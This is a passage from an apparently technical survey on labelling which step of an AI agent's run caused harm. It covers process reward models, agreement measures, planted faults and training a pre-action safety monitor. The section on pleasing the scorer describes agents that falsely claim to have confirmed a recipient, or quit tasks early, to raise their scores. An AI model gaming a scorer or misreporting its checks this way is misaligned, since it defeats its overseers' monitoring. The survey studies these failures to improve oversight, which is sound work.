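If the model gives a step a score of 0.9, that step adds about 0.11 to the loss if it was correct and 2.30 if it was wrong, so confident mistakes add the most to the loss. *SCI-PRM* (2026), which scores scientific reasoning with tools, instead uses regression to fit true-or-false labels from an automatic judge.

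A model can instead estimate the chance that the episode will end well. The loss can stay the same, but every step in a run gets the run's final outcome, success or failure, as its label. If a share p of the runs with a given history succeed and the model predicts q, the average loss for that history is −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q), which is smallest when q = p. The model therefore learns the success rate from labels that each record only one outcome.

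These scores can disagree about the same step. Including the bank details in the supplier report was correct if the auditor needed them, but it lowered the chance of a safe ending from 0.8 to 0.6. In a run without the bank details, writing to the wrong J. Marsh is a mistake, but the chance of a safe ending stays at 1. A developer needs the correctness score to check whether the agent did its job properly, and the forecast to see how much danger the agent is in.

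### From mathematics to tools

Process reward models became prominent in mathematics, where people could check a solution line by line. According to *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the dataset behind *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) has human labels for about 800,000 steps from 75,000 solutions. Math-Shepherd then replaced human labelling with automatic labelling. A language model continues the solution several times from each intermediate step, and the step's label depends on how often those continuations reach the right answer.

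A step's label can be the share of continuations from it that succeed, or 1 if any of them does. The choice would matter for safety. In the supplier report, each continuation from the folder listing has about a 0.2 chance of leaking, so at least one of 20 would leak 99% of the time. A label that recorded whether any continuation caused harm would therefore almost always mark the folder listing as harmful, while the share would be close to the actual risk.

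Continuing a calculation takes little compute, but continuing an agent's run requires restoring its environment. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* that long runs, unpredictable tool results and irreversible actions make both human labels and repeated continuations impractical at scale. Developers have still built scorers for agents, and *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, describes two of them. AgentPRM scores each step for promise (roughly, how well the run should turn out from that step on) and progress (how much the step improved the situation). SWE-TRACE uses written criteria to score the steps of software agents.

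Oh and colleagues rebuilt AgentPRM for WebShop, a simulated online shop, and trained it on 8,000 runs. An agent then attempted each of 100 shopping tasks eight times, and the scorer picked one attempt per task. Even though the scorer was trained on data from the same shop, its picks succeeded only 33% of the time, compared with 31% for an average attempt. Picking a successful attempt whenever there was one would have given 45%.

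Scorers trained on mathematics did little better than chance at choosing among agents' attempts. One such scorer, ThinkPRM-14B, was used to choose the best of eight attempts at each task in four sets of agent tasks. For one agent, the chosen attempts succeeded 33.6% of the time, compared with 33.1% for the average attempt. For another, the rates were 54.9% and 54.7%.

### How well models judge tool use

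For their benchmark, Fan and colleagues had people label all 8,509 agent steps in 1,000 runs covering web research, tool calls and customer service. A step gets +1 if it is correct and advances the task, 0 if it is reasonable but achieves little, and −1 if it is wrong or harmful. After a mistake, every step that depends on it also gets −1 until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated.

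The best of 20 language models, Gemini 3 Flash with extended reasoning, gave 81.6% of steps the right label but correctly identified the first error, or the absence of any error, in only 65.8% of runs. The labelling rule helps explain the gap. If the auditor needed the bank details, the six steps of the supplier report would get +1, +1, +1, −1, −1 and −1. A model that noticed nothing wrong until the agent sent the email would label five of the six steps correctly but miss the first error.

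The models also gave +1 too often and had particular trouble with steps labelled 0. Fan and colleagues suggest that the value of such a step often becomes clear only later, for example when the agent uses a fact it had looked up. The same reasoning applies to enabling steps, whose danger depends on what the agent does next.

Step labels can be useful even when no single label is reliable. On a set of research questions, Fan and colleagues filtered eight attempts at each question by predicted success, then used step labels to choose among the rest. This raised accuracy by 1.9 to 15.0 percentage points for all five models they tested. The percentages are consistent with a set of 53 questions, in which case the smallest gains amount to one more correct answer.

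*ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests a narrower skill. Each of its 984 cases gives the history so far, a correct next action and a plausible wrong one, and the scorer has to pick the correct action. Some wrong actions came from letting a model choose one step of an otherwise correct run. Others came from failed runs, where a language model marked the first wrong step and wrote a replacement. Three models then checked the pairs, and people agreed with 96 of 100 checked cases.

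Many open models and scorers built for mathematics or web browsing did not get much above 55% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Li and colleagues therefore trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on pairs of actions from two of the four sources. The basic version was trained to minimise −log p(y), where y is the position of the correct action. It improved on familiar kinds of task, but its accuracy fell by a relative 20.4% on unfamiliar ones. A version trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for each correct choice, improved on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks.

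Comparing two actions also doesn't show a safety reviewer whether either one is acceptable. If one action emails the bank details to one outsider and the other emails them to ten, the scorer can correctly rank the first higher even if neither is acceptable.

### Blame as a rise in the chance of harm

For safety, a developer could train the model to forecast harm instead of success. Let V₀ be the chance of harm before the first step and Vₜ the chance after step t. The blame for step t is then the rise it brings,

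Bₜ = Vₜ − Vₜ₋₁.

In the supplier report, the attachment scores 0.20, the wrong address 0.60 and every other step zero. Comparing reruns of neighbouring steps gave the same scores.

A process reward model with perfect forecasts would produce the following changes in V for the ten typical runs.

| What the agent does | Runs in ten | Change at the attachment | Change at the address |
|---|---|---|---|
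| Includes the details, picks the outsider (leak) | 2 | +0.20 | +0.60 |
| Includes the details, picks the auditor | 3 | +0.20 | −0.40 |
| Leaves out the details, picks the outsider | 2 | −0.20 | 0 |
| Leaves out the details, picks the auditor | 3 | −0.20 | 0 |

If training rewards each fall in V and penalises each rise, a leaking run still receives −0.8 in total and a safe run +0.2, the same as when training compared each run with the group average. But the group comparison gave the full −0.8 to every step, including the folder listing. With V, the attachment step receives −0.2, the address step −0.6 and the folder listing 0.

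As with the reruns, the split depends on the order of the decisions. If the address had come first, it would get 0.30 and the details 0.50. A developer who ranks mistakes by average blame across many runs is therefore partly measuring which decisions tend to come late.

V can also rise for reasons the agent did not choose. Suppose the contact tool returned the outsider in only half of all runs, and a leak was impossible in the others. The risk would be 0.1 before the lookup and 0.2 after a result that included the outsider, so step 2 would get 0.1 of blame even though the lookup was sensible. One more forecast, made between the action and its result, fixes this. If Q(h, a) is the chance of harm once the agent has chosen action a after history h, the agent's part of the increase is Q(h, a) − V(h), which researchers call the advantage of the action. The lookup's advantage is zero because the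 whole increase of 0.1 came from the tool's result.

### Harmless steps, broken rules and rare harms

Like Shapley shares, even perfect forecasts would penalise the agent for including bank details that the auditor needed. Attaching the details gets 0.20 in all five runs where the agent does so, including the three in which they reach the right person.

The opposite error occurs in the two runs where the agent sends a harmless report to the outsider. It skips the check on the recipient, as in the leaking runs, but the step gets no blame because the risk is already zero. An agent that usually handles harmless documents could break this rule hundreds of times with hardly any penalty.

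*CASEL* (2026), a method for deciding when an agent should pause before acting, uses a score that would avoid the first error. The score is the probability that the proposed action is invalid, multiplied by the damage it would do if it were. A legitimate attachment would score close to zero, no matter how careless the agent was later. But because the score covers one action at a time, a valid step that made a later disaster much more likely would also score close to zero.

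A rule can catch the skipped check whether or not harm follows. *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (Sha, Tian and colleagues, 2025) sorts users' requests and tools' outputs into benign, malicious and sensitive. For a sensitive request, the agent earns its reward only if it asks the user for confirmation and then obeys the answer. If the supplier report counted as sensitive, the agent would lose the reward for all four unchecked emails in the ten typical runs, including the two that did no damage. Catching an unnecessary attachment would require a separate rule about attachments.

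It is therefore better to keep separate correctness and risk scores than to add them together. The correctness score can come from labels like those in *ToolSafe*, which mark a proposed action as unsafe before it runs. The risk score can then help decide which faulty steps to fix first. It would be even more useful if its label measured how serious the harm is instead of marking every harm as 1, since leaking one supplier's account number is less serious than leaking a thousand.

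Rare harms are hard to forecast. If one run in 1,000 causes harm, 10,000 training runs will contain about ten harmful ones, and a model that always predicts zero will be right 99.9% of the time. An enabling step that doubles the risk raises V by only 0.001, which could easily be smaller than the model's error. Rarity also makes training on outcomes harder. *TAP* (2026) describes safety failures as tail events whose large penalties are averaged away over many successful runs.

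*TAP* includes a benchmark of 1,295 tasks in which the user's request is harmless and a hidden hazard appears with a small probability. Planting hazards more often would supply more positive labels, but a model trained on that data would overestimate the real risk. Developers can correct for this if they only add copies of real harmful runs. For example, if the copies make the ratio of harmful to safe runs 100 times what it is in practice, a forecast of 0.5 corresponds to a real chance of about 0.01. Developers can't make this correction for accidents they invented, because nobody knows how often those would happen.

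Another option uses neither outcomes nor step labels. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent on groups of four attempts at a task. If one attempt in 1,000 caused harm, 99.6% of these groups would contain no harm, and the agent would learn nothing from them if it were scored on harm alone. Instead, a language model compares every pair of attempts in a group and chooses the safer and more appropriate one. An attempt's reward is the number of comparisons it wins, plus half a point for each tie. This can reward care in attempts where nothing went wrong, but the reward applies to the whole attempt, so it does not identify the careful step.

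### Learning to please the scorer

An agent trained on step scores gets better at earning them, which may not make it safer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that if a process reward model favours steps that merely look plausible, the agent may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable. For example, if the scorer has learned that runs seldom leak data when the agent writes that it has confirmed the recipient, the agent can raise its score by writing this without confirming the recipient.

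Agents may also earn a good average score without completing the task. In the runs that Fan and colleagues collected, the smallest model had the lowest success rate but a relatively high share of correct steps, because it often gave up early on hard tasks. Rewarding the average correctness of steps would encourage agents to give up early. If training instead rewarded the total number of correct steps, an agent could increase its reward by adding harmless folder listings.

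Rewarding each step for how much it lowers V offers some protection against padding, because the rewards for a run add up to V₀ minus the final V, however many steps it contains. If the developer replaces the final forecast with the actual outcome, an agent that fools the scorer halfway through loses the gain at the end. This requires the outcome check to be right and training to use the whole sum. If training rewards each step only for its own change in V, the step that fooled the scorer is still rewarded.

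Forecasts also go out of date as the agent improves. Suppose training cuts the share of wrong addresses from 40% to 1%. Including the bank details now raises the risk by only 0.005, but the agent will still receive a penalty of 0.20 for including them until the developer retrains the scorer on new runs.

### Scores from a model's own training

Oh and colleagues compute a score, which they call the progress advantage, without training a scorer. They compare a language model trained by reinforcement learning with an earlier version of itself, called the reference. This training, which companies commonly use, rewards success and penalises the model for drifting from the reference.

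Let π(a | h) be the trained model's probability of taking action a after history h, and πᵣ(a | h) the reference's probability. Let R(h, a) be the expected future reward after that action, less later drift penalties, and let β set the strength of the penalty. The best possible trained model then satisfies

π(a | h) = πᵣ(a | h) exp(R(h, a)/β) / Z(h),

where Z(h) makes the probabilities add up to 1. In other words, training multiplies the probability of each action by a factor that grows with its expected reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

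β log [π(a | h) / πᵣ(a | h)] = R(h, a) − β log Z(h).

The last term equals the expected reward before the action minus the drift penalties, so the right-hand side is the action's advantage. Unlike earlier results of this kind, the formula holds when tool outputs are random, because R averages over them.

Suppose the reference model would pick each J. Marsh's address with probability 0.5, and the trained agent picks the outsider's with probability 0.4 and the auditor's with 0.6. With β = 1, the outsider's address scores log(0.4/0.5) = −0.22 and the auditor's scores log(0.6/0.5) = +0.18. The outsider's address, which is the wrong one, scores negative because training made it less likely.

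The formula is exact only for a model that training has fully optimised, and Oh and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can hardly check whether it has. Many training methods also limit the size of each update instead of penalising drift from a reference model. They show that such limits can keep a model close to its reference, but closeness alone does not make the formula true.

They also usually had to guess the reference, because companies seldom release the intermediate versions. In a controlled test, they trained a small model themselves and used the score to pick one of 128 attempts at each of 64 puzzles. With the true reference, every pick succeeded. When they used the public base model instead, the picks succeeded only 4.1 percentage points more often than random ones. In a second game, where moves sometimes failed at random, all the references gave similar improvements, and the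 results were still far from those of a perfect picker.

On the four sets of agent tasks where ThinkPRM barely helped, progress advantage raised the success rate of the chosen attempt to 38.8% for one agent and 62.1% for the other. These results are somewhat inflated, because the researchers tried 25 ways of combining the method's token scores into a score for the run and reported the best one for each setting. When they used the same way for every setting, progress advantage still had the best average rank of the eight methods, but its lead was smaller.

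Oh and colleagues identify the decisive error in a Who&When run as the step with the lowest progress-advantage score. They compare this method with AgenTracer's 8-billion-parameter model, which was trained on more than 2,000 failures labelled by correcting steps or planting faults. That model found 20.7% of the labelled steps in the long runs. In the short runs, it found 42.9% when given the correct answer to the task and 37.3% without it. Progress advantage rivalled the model on the long runs, which suggests that it found about one step in five there. Oh and colleagues call the method's results on both the long and short runs promising.

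That is a good result for a method that uses no step labels, but it is about half the 39.3% that Opus 4.8 found in long runs when Zheng and colleagues only prompted it. The method also discards the beginning of any record longer than 16,384 tokens, so it could miss an early mistake. GPT-4o produced the runs but other models scored them, so the scores reflect how training changed the scoring models, which may differ from what went wrong in GPT-4o.

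*AttnSR* (2026) also needs no separate scorer. It traces the agent's attention backwards from its final response to estimate which earlier steps mattered, then rewards or penalises those steps according to how the run ended. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, it improved the agent's results and reduced its interactions with the environment by 29.9%. But a step can matter to the final response without being at fault, so in a run that leaks information, this method could penalise the contact lookup as well as the step with the wrong address.

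Progress advantage has a more basic limitation for safety work, because it measures progress towards whatever the original training rewarded. If training rewarded finishing tasks, an agent that emailed the supplier report to both people called J. Marsh could score well despite the leak. A useful safety score would require a model that had been penalised for leaks during training often enough to change its choices.

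## Checking how far the labels agree

A developer who has labels from two methods can count how often both pick the same step. Some of those matches will happen by chance, and two methods can also agree because they make the same mistake. Almost all the evidence on agreement comes from task failures.

### Correcting for lucky matches

Suppose two methods name the same step in half of a set of episodes. In an episode of n steps, a labeller who guesses uniformly at random matches any given label with probability 1/n. The usual correction subtracts this chance agreement, c, from the observed agreement, p, and rescales the result so that perfect agreement is still 1:

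corrected agreement = (p − c) / (1 − c).

In six-step episodes like the supplier report, c is 1/6, so a 50% agreement rate becomes 0.40 after correction. At 145 steps, the median episode length in LongRCA Bench, the same rate becomes about 0.50.

Chance agreement is higher when near misses count as matches. HINTBench, whose episodes average 24 steps, counts any step within three steps of the label as a match. In a 24-step episode, that window covers up to seven steps, so a random guess can match 29% of the time. If two methods agree within that window in half of the episodes, their agreement after correcting for chance is only 0.29.

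An average distance between labels is harder to judge because its chance level isn't obvious. In an episode of n steps, two steps picked independently at random are (n² − 1)/(3n) steps apart on average.

| Steps in the episode | Exact match by guessing | Match within three steps by guessing, at most | Average distance between two guesses | 50% exact match after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17% | 100% | 1.9 | 0.40 |
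| 24 | 4% | 29% | 8.0 | 0.48 |
| 145 | 0.7% | 5% | 48 | 0.50 |

Sun and colleagues' annotators differed by 0.41 steps on average, which is good even for short runs, since two random picks in an eight-step run would be 2.6 steps apart on average. But a labeller can do better than random without reading the episode, by always naming the middle step. If the fault is equally likely to be anywhere in a 145-step episode, the middle step will be 36 steps away from it on average, compared with 48 for a random pick.

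Uniform guessing is also too easy to beat when faults cluster at particular positions. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, tested a rule that ignores the content of the run and always picks either the last step or the one before it, depending on the agent system. It was right in 51.4% of 6,257 runs from Who&When Pro, a set of failures with planted faults. Random guessing was right about 26% of the time on a sample of the same runs. A judge that scored 50% would get a corrected score of 0.33 against random guessing and slightly below zero against the position rule.

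### What kappa and rankings can hide

Kappa estimates chance agreement from how often each labeller uses each answer. If the answers are positions such as "last step", a labeller who always gives the same answer scores 0, however often that answer is right. However, kappa depends heavily on the mix of cases. In *RITE* (2026), a test of shopping agents whose tools fail silently, three people judged the results of 100 runs. All three agreed on 80 of them, yet kappa was only 0.477. If they were choosing between two answers, these figures imply that about 85% of their labels were the same answer, so they would often have agreed by chance.

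A single kappa for a whole dataset can hide low agreement on the harder cases. *BAITBENCH* (2026) measures whether agents take shortcuts planted in machine-learning tasks. Two language models judging the runs agreed 93.6% of the time overall, with a kappa of 0.872. On the one type of task that required finer judgement, kappa was 0.52, because the judges set different thresholds for what counted as noise.

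The gap was wider in *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026), which checked 200 labels naming the kind of root cause behind a failure. Kappa was 0.98 on simple factual questions and 0.33 on labels that depended on evidence in the run. A language model had proposed the second set of labels, and the author reviewing them accepted all 200, so the check shows little about whether two people would agree.

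*Canonical Procedural Actions* (2026) labels agents' actions rather than their mistakes. Two labelling passes agreed on about 98% of the actions, but on only 82% of those in which the agent takes a value from a record. Actions of this type accounted for half of the mismatches. The supplier-report agent takes the same type of action when it copies an address from the lookup.

Two methods can have a high rank correlation even when they disagree about which step is most to blame. Suppose one method ranks step 4 of the supplier report first and step 3 second, another reverses them, and both give the other four steps zero. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, is 0.92, mostly because the methods agree about the harmless steps. Rank correlation also ignores the size of the scores. Comparing reruns of neighbouring steps gives steps 3 and 4 scores of 0.20 and 0.60, and their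 Shapley values are 0.35 and 0.45, but the rank correlation is exactly 1.

Partial credit can reward a method for blaming everyone. *Aegis* (2025) is a benchmark for identifying which agents in a group were at fault. Xu and Gao found that blaming every agent gave an F1 score of 49.2%, almost the same as GPT-4.1's 50.0%. When they required exactly the right set of agents, blaming everyone scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%.

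None of these measures shows whether the labels are correct. In *BAITBENCH*, people labelled a few cases chosen for their difficulty. The two model judges had agreed with each other on 23 of these cases, and their shared verdict matched the person's on 18 of the 23.

### Scoring methods against a planted fault

Planting a fault shows which step is to blame without relying on anyone's opinion. The largest collection of planted faults is *Who&When Pro* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026), with 12,326 failures in text, image and video tasks. To make each one, the researchers replayed a successful run exactly up to a chosen step, added an instruction that made the agent commit an error there, then let it continue. They kept the run only if it failed.

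Exact replay preserves the steps before the fault, whereas regenerating the whole run can change them. But Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that *Who&When Pro* doesn't report any measurement of replay fidelity. As with AgenTracer's planted faults, some runs might also have failed without the fault. Resuming the runs from the same step with no fault added would show how many.

Jin and colleagues tested their trained scorer, ReCast, and several other methods on 1,251 of the text runs and on the natural failures in Who&When. The table gives the percentage of labelled steps that each method found.

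| Method | Who&When Pro (planted) | Who&When, short runs (natural) | Who&When, long runs (natural) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 25.7 | 16.4 | 5.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, all at once | 33.3 | 27.4 | 18.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, step by step | 63.6 | 32.0 | 19.0 |
| StepFinder | 69.8 | 22.9 | 19.0 |
| ReCast | 91.4 | 45.4 | 33.3 |

Shorter runs explain only part of the difference. The runs with planted faults average 5.9 steps, but even after correcting for random guesses, GPT-5.6 Luna's step-by-step score is 0.51 on those runs and 0.19 on the short natural runs. A likely reason is that the step-by-step judge stops at the first mistake it finds. If a run was going well until someone planted a fault, the first mistake is usually the planted one. By contrast, Qi and colleagues counted about 7.6 local errors per natural failure.

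StepFinder and ReCast had a further advantage because Jin and colleagues trained both on other runs from Who&When Pro before testing them on it. For the natural failures, they trained both on a separate collection.

### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

A planted fault is a poor test if its wording gives it away. Xu and Gao trained a simple classifier that scores each step using only the words in that step. It found the planted fault in all 311 runs by ALFAgent, an agent that plays a text game about household chores. GPT-4.1 read the whole record and found 58.8% of these faults. On 3,276 runs by another agent system, smolagents, the classifier found 95.2%.

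In one ALFAgent run, the agent writes that it has accounted for a book and should now put it in place, although it never found the book. Recognising this error should require reading the earlier steps, but the classifier recognised it without them. The words "already", "so" and "now" were among those it relied on most. Xu and Gao accept that the mistake may be plain enough in some faulty steps for a careful reader to notice, and their tests cannot separate this from traces left by planting the errors.

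ALFAgent's records contained another, certainly artificial clue. The agent's written reasoning stopped at the planted fault in 310 of the 311 runs. Small models trained on these labels found at least 99.7% of the faults. When Xu and Gao filled in plausible reasoning after the fault, the trained models' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such training, lost at most 9. Some of ReCast's 91.4% could come from clues like these.

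The AFTraj dataset contains both planted and natural failures, which allows a more direct comparison. A classifier that read one turn at a time located 65.7% of the 108 planted faults but only 20.0% of the 55 natural ones. GPT-4.1 located 48.1% and 54.5%. Each method was right in 82 of the 163 runs, so their overall scores were equal, but a different mix of planted and natural failures would have put one of them ahead.

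However, every coding failure in that test was planted, and most of the natural failures came from research questions. Among the research questions alone, the classifier's advantage on planted faults shrank from 45.7 points to 12.5, which could be due to chance. Xu and Gao therefore examined 468 more failures on research questions. A classifier that used the words of each turn found 64.2% of the planted faults, while one that used only features such as the turn's position and length found 44.6%. On natural failures, the classifier that used the words did no better than the other (58.1% against 63.1%). This is better evidence that planting leaves traces in the text.

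*Aegis* defends the use of planted faults by comparing the meaning of whole runs. The distance between its runs and those of a benchmark of real failures was 0.521, close to the 0.490 between two benchmarks of real failures. This is compatible with Xu and Gao's result, because a run can look natural overall and still contain one step that stands out. The test on single steps is more relevant to step labels.

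Planted faults may also differ in kind from real ones. *DataTrace* (2026) compared 258 planted failures in data-processing work with ten real incidents, which it tested repeatedly. Almost all the real incidents were silent logic errors, and the two sets had no fault types in common. GPT-5 found the cause in 43% of the planted cases and 70% of the real ones. GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-4o mini ranked in the same order on both sets, but three models would do so by chance one time in six.

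Zhao and colleagues set out four requirements for a defensible planted fault. It should match a documented type of failure, the altered run should resemble a clean one, a detector that looks only for traces of the planting should fail, and people should confirm that the step looks like a real fault. Zhao and colleagues say their own data did not meet the last requirement.

The same checks would help with safety datasets, since HINTBench and the runs of Felicia and colleagues contain violations placed at chosen steps. A classifier given one step at a time would be an easy first test. If it does as well as a judge given the whole episode, the benchmark cannot show that the judge used the connections between steps.

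### Labels from people, reruns and model judges

The clearest comparison of label sources comes from mathematics. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained the same type of scorer on labels from different sources. For rerun labels, a model continued each of 860,000 solutions eight times from every step. For judge labels, Qwen2.5-72B marked each step of the same solutions. The human labels came from an existing set of about 264,000 samples.

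| Source of the training labels | Finding the first wrong step (F1) | Choosing one of eight solutions (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Reruns | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Model judge | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| People | 56.5 | 64.9 |

Human labels worked best for finding errors, although there were far fewer of them. Part of their advantage could come from the solutions, because people labelled a different set. The labels from reruns and the judge cover the same solutions, so comparing them avoids this problem.

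The order reverses in the last column because a solution can contain a wrong step and still reach the right answer. A scorer that detects the wrong step may reject such a solution and lose a point. On such solutions, a scorer trained on human labels found the error 38.2% of the time, compared with 3.8% for one trained on an older set of rerun labels. Rerun labels would likewise miss the skipped check in the case of the report sent to the wrong J. Marsh, because that episode ended without harm.

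The Qwen researchers then kept only the solutions where the reruns and the judge agreed on where the error was, which were about 40% of the total. A scorer trained on this smaller set found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels, and much better than one trained on all the rerun labels.

Filtering by consensus could work badly for enabling steps. The researchers recommend counting a step as correct if any of its eight continuations succeeds. After step 3 of the supplier report, 60% of continuations are still safe, so the attachment will almost certainly count as correct. After step 4, none is safe, so the reruns place the first error there. If the auditor needed only totals, a good judge would place it at step 3, and the filter would discard the episode. If the auditor needed the bank details, the judge would also choose step 4, and the filter would keep the episode.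 The filtered data would therefore contain plenty of careless addresses but few unnecessary attachments.

Comparisons of step labels for agents usually cover two sources at a time. *Critic Experience Bank* (2026) labelled the steps of web and phone agents by checking each action against a reference solution, then asked a language model to label them again. The two sets agreed on 74–82% of steps. Most changes were from "unproductive" to "productive", because the reference check marked every departure from one correct path as unproductive. It would be a mistake to count those changes as the model's errors, since the two sources defined "productive" differently.

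Language models also disagree with one another when labeling the same failure. To label 1,496 failures for training ReCast, Jin and colleagues asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to name the root cause of each. The valid answers were unanimous for 766 runs, and two of the three models agreed on another 346. People had to decide the remaining 384, about a quarter of the total.

People also have trouble agreeing on steps. In the first round of labelling for TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues found a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 for the component at fault and 0.64 for the step. Alpha measures agreement and corrects for chance much as kappa does. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) similarly found that models and people agreed with each other less about how an agent had worked than about whether it had succeeded.

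Comparing human labels with reruns is harder to arrange. In *TrajAudit* (2026), annotators labelled the earliest decisive error in coding failures, with a kappa of 0.78. In 30 of the runs, they then corrected that step without looking at the reference solution and resumed the agent from there. *TrajAudit* takes the result as evidence that the labelled step is on a causal path to the failure, though it may not be the only cause.

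Such a test needs a comparison with other steps. *EDIT* (2026), which studies language models that grade exam answers, repaired the step its method selected, and 33.5% of the biology gradings recovered. Repairing a random step from a similar position recovered 30.0%, so the evidence for the selected steps is much weaker than the 33.5% alone would suggest. Reruns also rarely supported the annotator's labels in Shen and colleagues' coding experiment.

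### The supplier report under each method

Suppose the auditor needed only totals, so including the bank details was a mistake. Suppose also that company rules allow only the audit firm to receive those details. The table shows what each method would identify if it worked as intended.

| Method | Earliest decisive error | First unsafe step | Last preventable step | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
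| People reading the record | 3 | 5 | 5 | Not knowing what the auditor needed |
| Language model reading the record | 3 | 5 | 5 | Noticing only the wrong address |
| Reruns with a corrected action and a placebo | 3 | No answer without the rule | 5 | Too few reruns |
| Resampling, using the point of commitment | 4 | No answer | 4 | Too few reruns |
| Influence on the choice of address | 2 | No answer | No answer | A later copy of the address |
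| Process reward model scoring correctness | 3 | 5, if its training labels used this rule | No answer | Unfamiliar kinds of task |
| Process reward model forecasting harm | 4 | No answer | No answer | Forecasts from an older version of the agent |

Many of these disagreements come from differences in definition. For example, resampling identifies step 4 as the last chance to prevent the leak because it covers only what the agent might have done, while a person chooses step 5 because somebody else could still block the email. More data would not resolve these disagreements, but using the same definition for every method would remove some of them and show which methods cannot apply it.

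A method can also answer a different question from the one it was given. *TempoBench* (2025) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 which inputs had been necessary for a system's output at each of eight steps. The model found the one necessary input but also wrongly named others at five steps. The written account described the state the system had reached, and the model explained that state instead of the output. In the supplier report, a judge that is asked what caused the leak might similarly explain how the draft came to have that address.

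Repeating the same method can give a different answer because of noise. Suppose an investigator tests step 3 with five reruns that leave out the bank details and five that repeat the original action. The corrected runs never leak, and the others each leak with probability 0.4. All five of the others will be safe 8% of the time. The attachment would then seem irrelevant, and the label would move to step 4 purely by chance. With 20 reruns of each kind, this would almost never happen.

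If the definitions match and repetition does not help, one of the labels is probably wrong, and annotators can find out by checking the facts behind them. For example, an annotator who names step 4 because they think the auditor needed account numbers can ask the auditor. Rerun labels can also be consistently wrong. *SCAN* (2025) traces much of the noise in rerun labels for mathematics to the limitations of the model that completes the solutions, so extra reruns with the same weak model would repeat its bias.

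### A study that would compare all the methods

No study seems to have applied human labels, model readings, reruns and process reward scores to the same unsafe episodes. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* leaves even a formal multi-annotator study of the decisive step to future work. The following design would fill the gap.

**Sample.** The researchers would collect 200 unsafe episodes in which nobody planted a fault, using simulated workplaces that software can restore. On tasks that go wrong about 20% of the time, this would take roughly 1,000 runs. They would select the episodes before anyone labelled them and keep the disputed ones. They would also add 100 harmless runs, so that labellers could not assume something had gone wrong, and 50 planted faults, to test each method against a known answer.

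Three people who know the work would label every episode, first one step at a time and then with the whole record. A language model would get the same records and guideline. No labeller would see another's answers or start from a model's draft. The process reward model would be trained on other tasks. Each method would try to identify the earliest decisive error, the first unsafe step, the last preventable step and any enabling steps, and could answer "none".

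Before using any reruns, the researchers would measure how closely replays match the live run, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend, and publish the result. If the episodes averaged 24 steps, 20 reruns from every step would take 96,000 runs. The researchers could then add 60 more reruns before and after each step that any method had identified, and do the same for a random step that no method had identified.

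For each of the six pairs of methods and each definition, the researchers would report exact matches, matches within one step, and an agreement score corrected for where faults usually fall. They would calculate intervals by resampling whole groups of episodes that share a task, as Xu and Gao do. With 200 independent episodes, an observed agreement of 50% would have a 95% interval of about 43% to 57%.

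The researchers also need to measure how often each method agrees with itself. If two people choose the same step only 60% of the time, and people and reruns match 55% of the time, the choice of method can explain little of the disagreement. The researchers should also report enabling steps separately. If only 60 of the 200 episodes contained one, the interval around 50% would widen to about 13 points either side, so a team mainly interested in enabling steps would need to collect more episodes that contain them.

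## Using step labels in training, monitoring and incident review

The damage a mistaken label does depends on who uses it. For a developer training a model on the labels, the most damaging mistake is one repeated across many episodes, because the model will learn it as a rule. For a live monitor, it is placing the last preventable step after the harm has happened. An investigator does the most damage by settling on one cause and leaving another in place.

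### Training a monitor on the three landmarks

Gu and colleagues use their signal, boundary and last preventable step to train StepSafe, a small language model that checks each action before it runs. StepSafe can ask for clarification, stop the action, or let the agent continue. During training it works through recorded episodes. If it lets the agent continue, it sees the next action, and if it asks or stops, the replay ends. Each choice earns a score that depends on the stage the episode has reached.

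| Stage | Steps in the supplier report | Continue | Ask | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the signal | 1, 2 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| From the signal until the boundary | 3, 4 | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| At the boundary, with harm still to come | none | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| After the boundary, before the last preventable step | none | −1 | −0.5 | +1 |
| At the last preventable step | 5 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The second column assumes that bank details may go only to the audit firm, and that the labeller treated the attachment as the first visible sign of risk. In a safe episode, continuing earns +1 at every step.

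A single reward for the whole replay would penalise the monitor for correctly continuing at step 1 if it later missed the email. Gu and colleagues instead compare each response only with other responses to the same proposed action and history. A response with score σᵢ gets the advantage

Aᵢ = σᵢ − (average score of the other responses at that point).

Suppose StepSafe produces four responses at step 4, of which two continue, one asks and one stops. Continuing gets an advantage of −1.17, asking +1.50 and stopping +0.83. Training therefore makes asking more likely, regardless of what the monitor does at step 5.

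Most steps need no intervention, so they would dominate training if every response counted equally. Gu and colleagues give the steps that call for intervention half of the total training weight, however few there are. Another of their experiments shows the danger of imbalance, as a model trained to imitate all the step labels, 85% of which were "continue", failed to stop 67.1% of harms in time.

Comparing the responses at a point provides no training signal when they all earn the same score. Before reinforcement learning began, Gu and colleagues sampled eight responses at each of 4,111 points. At 5.0% of those points, all eight were wrong about whether to intervene. A second training signal covers such cases. The model scores its own response again, this time given the correct label, and training reinforces the words that the label made more likely. Safe steps have no violation to explain,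 so the monitor writes rules from its own repeated false alarms. A rule is kept only if it clears at least half of the false alarms it is tested on and none of the similar real violations.

### What the landmarks added

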